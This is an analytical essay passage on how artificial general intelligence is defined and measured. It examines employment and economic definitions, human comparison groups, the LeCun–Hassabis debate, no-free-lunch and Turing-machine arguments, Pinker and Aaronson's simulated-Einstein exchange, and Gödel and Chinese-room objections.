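Burnell and colleagues say the people in the sample should have the same tools as the machine, but tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers. Taking the tools away causes a different problem, because customers use the whole system. The same difficulty led to two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and Burnell and colleagues think researchers will have to settle it separately for each test.

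The framework does not yet show how far away AGI is, because the published profiles describe imaginary systems. There are few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build more.

### Doing human work

An employer may not care about a machine's attention or metacognition as long as it can do the job. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which a machine would pass if it could do the jobs people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The test gives forecasters a target, a scale and a threshold, provided they can agree on a list of jobs.

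OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This standard is easier to meet than Nilsson's test because it covers most work instead of all of it, but harder because the systems have to outperform people, not just do an acceptable job.

"Most" could refer to the number of jobs or to their value. In an economy with 45 desk workers who earn $60,000 each and 55 manual workers who earn $30,000 each, a machine that outperforms all the desk workers could do 45% of the jobs, but those jobs pay 62% of the wages. The machine would meet the definition by value but not by number of jobs.

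The date of the list of jobs matters too. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. Tractors and harvesters now outperform people at much of that work, but nobody calls them AGI. If the list includes only the jobs that people still do, each job disappears from it when machines take that job over, so machines might never do most of what is left.

The charter does not mention cost. Astra played ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than most people, but it cost far more per game than the human testers did. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a machine that costs 100 times as much as a worker would match the worker's cost after about three years and four months. Adding a cost condition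 to the definition could delay the arrival of AGI by that long.

Whether a definition includes physical work makes a bigger difference. In the imaginary economy, the machine can do 45% of all jobs but 100% of desk jobs. Morris and colleagues do not require physical ability for AGI, and they suspect that OpenAI doesn't either, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. Others do, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose five proposed tasks for testing AGI include working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

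Morris and colleagues want a definition based on what a system could do, whether or not it is allowed to, because laws or public opinion might keep a capable machine doctor out of hospitals for years. This seems right for a definition of intelligence, but it gives forecasters less to observe, since counting the machines at work is easier than carefully testing what idle ones could do.

Money is an even worse guide to intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. People also use plenty of intelligence for things that nobody pays them to do, such as comforting a friend.

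### Which person to compare with

Suppose that two adults in every hundred can write computer programs, and that a machine programs better than one of the two but not the other. The machine is better than 99 of the hundred adults, since 98 of them can't program at all, but it is only average among programmers. It may be much worse than the best programmer in the world, or than a software company.

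The definitions make different choices about this.

| Comparison | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The median person | Genewein and colleagues, for AGI |
| Adults who finished upper secondary school | Burnell and colleagues |
| A well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Adults who have the skill in question | Morris and colleagues |
| Large groups of experts | Genewein and colleagues, for superintelligence |

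Shane Legg co-wrote all three Google DeepMind papers in the table, but each compares AI with a different group of people. Genewein and colleagues equate their median person with "Competent AGI" in the Levels grid, although that level compares machines with skilled adults.

The standard of a well-educated adult is more demanding than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% means mastery of everything they test, not just having a degree. To reach it, a person would need top marks in several school subjects, the ability to solve competition mathematics problems, a good memory and a sense of rhythm. If a typical graduate would score 80%, a machine that scored 80% would match the graduate but still not count as an AGI. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI for lacking robust comparisons with people.

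Some people compare AI with whole organisations. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI's ladder of progress included AI that can do the "work of an organization", a category missing from the Levels grid. An organisation can contain a lawyer, an engineer and an accountant, so matching it takes many more skills than matching any one employee. The machine also has to coordinate the work. However, a company can make thousands of copies of a capable machine, which it can't do with a capable employee.

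A comparison with people also depends on what tools the people have. An accountant with a spreadsheet is faster than one with a pencil, and one with a language model may be faster still, so "as good as an accountant" is a different threshold in each case. Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as technology improves, so human level keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for help. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A forecast about AGI could also specify the year of the technology that people are allowed to use.

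## Whether general intelligence exists

All the definitions that compare machines with people depend on the assumption that people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks they don't. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". If he is right, people who forecast when AGI will arrive may be predicting something that can't exist.

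### Whether people are specialised

LeCun's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. "General intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence.
2. Human intelligence is highly specialised, because evolution shaped it to help people survive.
3. So the term names something that isn't general, and the concept makes no sense.

LeCun's favourite evidence that people lack general intelligence is chess. Playing well means searching a vast tree of possible moves, and people don't have the memory for it. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at chess. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago but robots still struggle with things any cat can do.

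Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cover every possible task. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he considers brains "extremely general". He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

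LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence, because they think people have neither. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, looks good at chess only because other people are even worse. He isn't good compared with the best programs, and writing a program that plays much better than he does is not particularly hard.

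This shows that people play chess badly, not that they can do only a few kinds of task. Carlsen can also read a contract and find his way around an unfamiliar airport, and a chess program can do neither. If anything, chess is evidence that human intelligence is broad. People didn't evolve to play it, yet they learned it well enough that no machine beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

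Hassabis's example of the 747 is better evidence of what a civilisation can do than of what one brain can do. No single person could have invented the plane. It took thousands of engineers, who relied on centuries of other people's science.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object that it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then use people as the model of it. That would be a good objection to anyone who claimed to have discovered that people are general, but people often define a word by pointing at examples. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument of this kind, in which humans clearly have general intelligence, a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, and nobody needs an exact boundary to see the difference. If "general" means "about as broad as a person", people are general by definition, but it still takes evidence to show that a particular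 machine is.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a good definition of AGI must be feasible, consistent and measurable. They reject definitions that cover every task as infeasible, and definitions that cover only human tasks as inconsistent, because such a system wouldn't be general. Together, these objections rule out almost any definition, but only if "general" has to mean "covering everything". A doctor can be a general practitioner without being able to do brain surgery. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who grants that bats are better than people at interpreting sonar and calculators are better at arithmetic, but still distinguishes these narrow abilities from general intelligence.

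LeCun seems to accept the idea of general AI under another name. He told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, which he would call human-level AI. On the podcast he called people who expect AGI in a year or two "delusional", which assumes that the term means enough for their prediction to be wrong. He and Hassabis also agree more than their argument suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's, and LeCun also thinks today's language models are not enough.

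### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun also has a mathematical argument. He told Manyika that the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, mean there can never be a completely general intelligence.

The version for learning is easiest to state for yes-or-no questions. Take any finite list of questions and set some of them aside for practice. A learner sees the right answers to the practice questions and then guesses the others. Let f be an answer key for the whole list, and let S(A, f) be the share of the unseen questions that learner A gets right when f is the correct key. Then for any two learners, A and B:

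average of S(A, f) over every possible f = average of S(B, f) over every possible f = ½

Suppose a learner has to answer a yes-or-no question about each of ten pictures, and it sees the answers for eight. The other two answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever the learner guesses, it will get both right in one of these cases, one right in two, and neither right in the remaining case, for an average of one out of two. A learner that guesses the opposite of what the first eight answers suggest will have the same average.

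The proof is correct, but it gives every answer key the same weight, and nearly all of them are patternless. For a long list of questions, fewer than one key in 1,000 could come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the key. The rest are more or less lists of coin tosses, so practising on some of the questions can't help with the others. Being unable to learn to predict coin tosses is no great limitation on human intelligence.

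Real problems have structure. In a photograph, for example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real-world data are highly structured and that different kinds of data share much of their structure. A single type of model biased towards simple explanations can therefore do well at many problems, and unified neural networks increasingly do tasks that once needed specialised systems.

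LeCun describes the theorems as showing that any system can learn only "a small number of tasks" efficiently. This is true if he means a small share of all possible tasks. With 1,000 unseen questions, a learner will get at least 60% right on only about one in seven billion of the possible answer keys. But there are about 10^301 possible keys, so it will do that well on about 10^291 of them. The theorems set no useful limit on how many of the tasks people care about could be among those.

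The theorem also doesn't favour specialised systems over general ones. Averaged over every possible key, a learner designed for one subject does no better than a learner designed for all of them. Under the theorem, a learner can succeed only if it assumes something about the world. That assumption can be as broad as "simple patterns are more common than complicated ones", which Legg and Hutter built into their measure.

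Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so it will lose to one that concentrates on a few. This is a different argument from the theorem, and it assumes that effort spent on one task is wasted on the others. A child who learns to read, however, does not have to learn again for each new book. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common, but warn that it can also do harm when they compete for capacity in the same model. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given set of tasks.

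### The appeal to Turing machines

Hassabis also made a mathematical argument based on Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. Some Turing machines can run any program that any computer can run. He wrote that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and that a general system of this kind can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

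He is right that people face no absolute barrier. Someone with a pencil and unlimited paper and patience could follow any program step by step. Carlsen could play exactly like Deep Blue by working through its program by hand. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute, Carlsen would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play.

However, a home computer from the 1980s would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Learning usually involves finding the right program, which is much harder than running one somebody else wrote. Trying every 100-bit program at a billion a second would take about forty trillion years. Goldfeder and colleagues make much the same objection, arguing that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have limited memory, time and attention, and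 can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Taken alone, Hassabis's argument would make an old home computer general, and LeCun's would make nothing general. A forecaster needs to know how many useful tasks a system can learn in a reasonable time, and the mathematics in either argument doesn't help with that.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure an SAI by how quickly it learns new skills. They think this is more practical than testing what a system can already do, because the list of possible skills is endless.

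Measuring how fast a system learns still requires a list of skills. A system might learn Portuguese in an hour and plumbing in a year, so its average speed depends on which skills the tester picks and how much each one counts. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open what makes a task useful. They also don't say how quickly a system must learn to count as an SAI, so their proposal provides a scale but no clear threshold.

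The definition of SAI also relies on the range of tasks that people can do, which its proponents refuse to call general. If "any task humans can do" is clear enough to define SAI, it is clear enough to define AGI. The main practical difference is that SAI is harder to reach, because it has to beat people at every task instead of matching them.

Goldfeder and colleagues may still be right to recommend building specialised systems. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and argue that such a system shouldn't also have to do unrelated jobs like folding laundry. A specialist will often beat a generalist at the specialist's own job. This is a reason not to use a general system for everything, but it doesn't show that nobody can build one. Goldfeder and colleagues also suggest combining specialised models into larger systems. A large enough system of this kind, if it could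 pick the right specialist for each job, might look just like an AGI to its users.

### Whether intelligence is many mechanisms

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay in which the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He finds most descriptions of AGI either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way," which doesn't explain what "smarter" means, or mystical, such as a power to solve any problem.

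Pinker exempts the g factor from this criticism, but he doesn't think g is a mechanism. In his view, it sums up many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. He compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how cars move.

Pinker would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, depends on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it plays under professional or college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that there will be no all-powerful superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

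Pinker's complaint about definitions fairly describes a lot of loose talk, but Legg and Hutter's formula was already fifteen years old when he wrote. Though it has serious faults, the formula is neither circular nor mystical, and it is close to Pinker's own definition. He writes about attaining "a goal in an environment", and they write about achieving "goals in a wide range of environments".

Pinker is also right that a strategy is intelligent only in relation to a goal and an environment, but it doesn't follow that each combination of the two needs its own intelligence. A hotel can have 200 different locks and one master key that opens them all. Whether one mechanism can serve many goals is an empirical question, so defining intelligence can't settle it.

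Comparing g with horsepower helps forecasters. One horsepower is roughly the power needed to lift 550 pounds by one foot every second. Someone in 1920 could have plotted the horsepower of new cars and estimated when one would reach 1,000, without knowing how the engines worked. But unlike horsepower, g has no fixed unit and no zero.

### Fuzzy concepts and true claims

The blogger Scott Alexander answered this kind of scepticism in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), without naming Pinker. He compares intelligence with strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things and so on. These abilities tend to go together, so one word can cover them all without there being some pure essence of strength.

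Alexander compares intelligence to strength, a word that can't always be used to rank two people. Tyson might outbox Arnold Schwarzenegger but lift less, and then there would be no way to settle which of them is stronger. Similarly, Alexander thinks that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but that there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Alexander says people should stop using the word "strength" if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight.

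Human intelligence meets that standard well. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. The SAT figure is on the high side. The average correlation across a wide range of mental tests is nearer 0.5, which is still far from zero. The scores of AI models are correlated too.

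The analogy works less well between people and machines. A forklift can lift far more than Tyson but can't box or open a jar, so it makes more sense to say which tasks it does better than to ask whether it is stronger than he is. Today's AI systems can do a much wider range of tasks than a forklift, but their abilities are still far more uneven than a person's. A machine will clearly be "more intelligent than a typical person" if it is better at almost everything, but this is unclear while it is much better at some things and much worse at others.

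Alexander's reply therefore shows that general intelligence is a meaningful concept, but leaves it vague. A vague concept is still enough to forecast a range of dates for general AI.

### Better and better gadgets

Pinker's 2022 prediction was a good one because it could be checked later. He asked why anyone would want a single system instead of the best possible driver, translator, dishwasher-emptier, babysitter and predictor of protein shapes. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show off what it could do.

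People now use the same language model for all three. GPT-6 Astra can also do research mathematics, search the web, operate ordinary computer programs and learn unfamiliar games. These jobs have different goals and environments, so Pinker's reasoning would have suggested a different gadget for each.

He could reply that Astra is a single gadget for continuing text, and that all these jobs involve text. He wrote that GPT-3 was awesome at its designed-in goal of extrapolating text. But if a gadget can do most of the work in an office, calling it a gadget no longer tells us much about its limits.

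The prediction has held up better for tasks other than desk work. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are still "really specialized", although he hopes for more general ones. Chatbots also do not empty dishwashers. So far, one mechanism has served a surprisingly large group of goals, but not all of those on Pinker's list.

Pinker also pointed out that GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training, or 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak quite well after three years. This is good evidence that the model didn't learn language the way a child does, but weaker evidence about what such a model can eventually do. As Pinker says, an aeroplane can match or exceed a bird while working differently.

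### Realists and pluralists

Disputes like these can last a long time because each side can explain the same results. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the two sides realists and pluralists. Realists believe intelligence is a single capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists believe there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that nobody can rank them on one scale.

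Pluralists cite the desert ant, for example, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. In a forest, an animal that used landmarks would do better. A realist would say that both animals are solving the same problem of finding a good path, and a pluralist would say that only a human observer sees it as one problem.

| Observation | Realist explanation | Pluralist explanation |
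|---|---|---|
| Larger models do better on many tests | The models are approaching a general ability | Developers have optimised for those tests |
| One model does well in many fields | It can reason in general | Its training text has useful patterns for every field |
| An ability appears suddenly in larger models | The model has made a real leap | A pass mark made gradual progress look sudden |
| A model fails at planning or physical common sense | It needs more training or a missing part | It works in a fundamentally different way from a mind |

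Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that more data alone may not settle such disagreements. That seems too pessimistic, because the two views lead to different expectations about results nobody has seen yet. A realist should expect a model that improves at mathematics to improve at unrelated tasks too, including ones its developers never thought of. A pluralist should expect the improvement to extend only to tasks close to the model's training data, and some failures to persist however large models become.

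The evidence so far is mixed. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 favour the realists, because the test uses unfamiliar games, although OpenAI may have trained the model on games of the same general type. The scores for long-term memory favour the pluralists, since GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in several other areas but not in storing new memories.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment is its own kind of intelligence, almost any species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest pluralists might do better to ask how dangerous, efficient or innovative a system is compared with others.

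AGI doesn't depend on the realists being right, because a machine can have a wide range of abilities without a single mechanism that produces them all. A machine could use a thousand unrelated mechanisms to do everything a person can do, and most definitions would count it as an AGI.

The dispute still affects forecasts of when general AI will arrive. Suppose an AI system lacks five human abilities, and each has a 20% chance of reaching human level in any year. If all five depend on one underlying capacity and arrive together, the chance of having them all within five years is about 67%. If they arrive independently, it is about 14%. A realist and a pluralist could therefore agree about the target, the present state of AI and the speed of progress on each ability, and still make very different forecasts.

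### Description and approval

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health or well-being, because the word describes how someone behaves and also implies that behaving that way is good. A critic can argue from this that people with different values will apply the word differently even when they agree on the facts. The critic can then conclude that more facts will never settle whether a machine is generally intelligent, and that measuring its general intelligence is pointless.

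Definitions of AGI contain value judgements. OpenAI's counts only economically valuable work, and the one in "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that putting the mental above the physical is a value judgement that the paper never explains. They also note that its stated aim was only to give researchers a common language. Yet "Levels of AGI" rejects purely economic tests because people value other things too.

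In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", mostly from politics, art and morality, over which competent speakers will always disagree. Democracy is a typical example. Two people may know everything about a country with fair elections and weak courts and still argue about whether it is a democracy, because each wants to reserve that term of praise for what matters most to them.

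*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Gallie's idea to AGI. The word "intelligence" expresses approval, and the concept has many parts and is open to revision as new cases turn up. The rival camps also know they are disputing the word and use the dispute to their advantage. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all sides recognise a shared model example. A human being is the obvious candidate, but LeCun would reject it. The paper argues that even this partial fit is reason to expect that better AI systems won't end the dispute by themselves.

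Hanna and Bender's criticism is more political. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. In their view, the term exists to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. They mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. They think promises of AGI help companies avoid accountability, win public money and resist regulation, and they advise readers to ask what problems the people making these promises want to hide.

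These are good reasons to distrust a company that announces it has built AGI. But the motive for choosing a definition doesn't determine whether a machine meets it. An estate agent has an obvious reason to include the garage in the size of a house, but a buyer can still measure the house with or without it. Microsoft and OpenAI's profit target serves its authors' finances more plainly than any other definition in Hanna and Bender's article, yet Hanna and Bender call it "much more well-defined" than the others.

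### Whether contested use prevents measurement

Poverty is a contested concept too, and most people who use the word express disapproval. People disagree about how little money makes someone poor, and about whether money is the right thing to measure. Statisticians can still count how many people live on less than $3 a day. Someone who has $2 a day, and whose income grows by 4% a year, will pass $3 after about ten years and $8 after about 35. The choice of line depends on values, but once somebody has chosen it, anyone can calculate when a steadily growing income will cross it.

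Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that they are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, the claim couldn't be settled without evidence that machines were replacing workers. People with different priorities can disagree about which definition matters while accepting what each one implies.

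The more precisely a definition of general intelligence specifies what to measure, the more of the term's ordinary meaning it is likely to leave out. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the old complaint that this makes intelligence testing circular. Defining AGI as a score of 90% on some exam would make it perfectly measurable, but a forecast of that score might interest almost nobody.

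A company that can pick its definition of AGI after seeing the results can announce AGI whenever that is convenient, and a critic with the same freedom can always deny that it has been reached. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who checks the result and who may change the rules later.

People can change their standard for AGI without acting in bad faith. In May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, according to The Decoder. If he had written down his standard in 2019, he could now check whether today's models meet it.

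## The argument that brains show it can be built

People who can't agree on a definition of general intelligence can still point to something that has it. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, and can learn Portuguese, plumbing and tax law. Many people conclude that a machine could do the same. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
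2. Brains are physical systems.
3. People could build something that reproduces or matches what these physical systems do.
4. So artificial general intelligence is possible in principle.

LeCun rejects the first premise. Most other critics say that brains are more than physical mechanisms, or that nobody could build anything to match them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared artificial intelligence to flight. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) quote his 1976 remark that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it.

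### How much follows from the argument

The argument's conclusion is only that some artefact could have general intelligence. Forecasters usually have a more specific claim in mind, and each such claim needs its own support.

| Claim | What it needs besides the argument |
|---|---|
| Something people build could have general intelligence | Nothing |
| A digital computer could have it | A computer of practical size can do whatever matters in a brain |
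| Today's methods could produce it | Training on data can find the right program |
| It will arrive soon | An estimate of how much work is left and how fast it is going |

If general intelligence depended on chemistry that only living cells have, a laboratory might still grow an AGI from cells, but no computer program could be one.

### Chalmers's versions

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted a stronger conclusion, with at least a rough date. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments for it. One is about copying the brain:

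1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be a human-level AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating a brain means simulating its inner workings closely enough to get roughly the same patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Things that might prevent it include a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest.

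Chalmers supports the claim about emulation by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. That may be true in principle, but a brain has about 10^26 atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. Even one calculation per atom per step would require 10^41 calculations for each second of brain activity. Emulation is practical only if engineers can leave out nearly all of this detail.

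Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that they can. *Identifying and investigating emergent behaviour in neural systems* describes a position called practical pessimism, on which the brain's workings follow from its parts in principle but the necessary computing or observation is out of reach. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that complexity could prevent anyone from explaining the mind in physical terms even if it is entirely physical. However, people may be able to build something they can't explain. Evolution built brains without explaining anything, and Chalmers's other argument starts from there:

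1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce it too, before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Engineers have foresight and evolution does not, so they should be able to work much faster. Chalmers admits that a critic could say evolution needed an enormously complex history or a huge amount of luck, and he claims only to have made a reasonable initial case.

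Emulating a brain doesn't by itself produce intelligence beyond human level, because making an accurate copy more accurate won't make it more intelligent. An engineer could run the copy faster, though, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson based a thought experiment on that possibility.

### A simulated Einstein

Aaronson was replying to Pinker, who had called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. But he thought he could describe a machine that almost anyone would call superintelligent. It would respond to everything as Albert Einstein would have, but think a thousand times as fast.

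If the machine started with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, Aaronson wrote, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The arithmetic is about right. At a thousand times Einstein's speed, a year of thought takes just under nine hours, and the decade between the two theories takes less than four days. After a year, the machine would have done as much thinking as Einstein could have done in a thousand years at his peak.

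The machine could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Nobody has the information to do this, though Aaronson notes that we might have had it if the pathologist who took the brain had used cold formaldehyde instead of warm. But he is asking only whether such a machine is possible. He imagines the simulated Einstein, which would never age, in a comfortable simulated study, talking to living physicists. It could suggest experiments to them, although the wait for results would feel excruciatingly long to it.

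Aaronson then adds simulations of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen, and Pinker himself. They run a thousand times faster than the originals and can work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thinks they would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth, leaving people little to do except understand their ideas and carry them out. If so, superintelligence is a coherent idea, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question. Aaronson accepts that building it might take millennia.

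Pinker answered that Einstein's genius did not extend to many other fields. In the early 1950s, Einstein declared that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, which Pinker considered neither far-sighted nor workable. Producing such advice in seconds instead of years would not improve it.

He also objected that a constant speed-up barely helps with an exponential search. Suppose a scientist looks for the right theory by trying every string of bits, starting with the shortest. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so a scientist who works a thousand times faster gets only about ten bits further in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. If the slow scientist can try every theory of up to 40 bits, the fast one can try every theory of up to 50, and neither will find a theory that is 200 bits long. Pinker thinks success depends on knowing where to look, which is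 a matter of quality rather than speed.

His last objection was that experiments take time. If a discovery requires five years of thought and five years of work on a particle accelerator, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from ten years to five years and two days.

Aaronson replied that his machine is a copy of Einstein's brain, so even before anyone speeds it up, it has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possible theories. He could have imagined a mind with more of that talent, but he didn't want to assume anything that might be impossible.

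This is a good answer to the point about exponential search. The point about experiments is stronger, but it doesn't apply to every discovery. Mateus Araújo, who commented on the exchange, argued that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein published the theory. A faster thinker could have saved most of that time.

It is less clear how much more Einstein would have discovered with a thousand years. The computer scientist Ernest Davis asked readers to imagine speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. He expected thousands of mediocre papers. *Einstein-Years*, a blog post by a theoretical physicist, points out that Einstein spent decades of his 76 years on a unified theory that led nowhere. The physicist suspects that a single simulated Einstein would eventually run out of useful ideas, but that a simulated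 community would avoid this by continually producing new kinds of scientist. After all, a century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, today's main theory of particles.

Aaronson's argument needs only the community of simulated scientists. Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are separate, so a faster copy of Einstein would not be more intelligent. But a chess player who gets a thousand minutes for every minute an equally good opponent gets will usually win, and people competing with Aaronson's simulated scientists would be at the same disadvantage as that opponent.

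### Gödel's theorem

The thought experiment assumes that a computer can do whatever Einstein's brain did. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later made a similar case. Both relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Gödel showed that for any consistent set of mathematical rules that a computer can follow and that covers ordinary arithmetic, one can write a statement about numbers that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules could prove it, they would contradict themselves. So they can't prove it, which means that it is true. Lucas concluded that a person can see the truth of a statement that a machine following these rules can never prove, so the person is not that machine.

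But the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody could check that for a set of rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. People also often contradict themselves. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) points out that earlier claims of this kind depended on assuming that people are infallible. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's result to language models, accepts that the result also limits people if their reasoning is a finite system of the same kind.

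People also have blind spots much like the machine's. Everyone except Lucas can assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradiction, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* gives a more recent version of the objection. It argues that a computer cannot construct the proof of Kruskal's tree theorem, a result about infinite sequences of branching diagrams, although it can check such a proof. But a computer that can check proofs can also find this one by going through every string of symbols in order of length until one passes the check. This would take absurdly long, and no mathematician works that way, but it shows that a computer can find the proof in principle.

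AI systems have also found proofs that mathematicians had missed, using better methods than that. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos then found a different disproof.

Even if Penrose is right, artificial general intelligence is possible in the weak sense. He thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism. As Chalmers points out, engineers could then build a machine that used the same processes. To rule that out, a critic has to claim that some of what the brain does isn't mechanical and can't be reproduced artificially. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider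 the matter entirely settled.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made a different kind of objection in 1980. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* retells his story, in which someone who knows Chinese pushes notes under the door of a room and gets perfectly fluent replies. The person inside speaks only English and looks up each reply in an enormous book, without understanding a word of it. Searle concluded that a computer could hold a conversation just as well without understanding anything.

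Searle's objection is about understanding, not performance, since the room in his story performs as well as a fluent speaker. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

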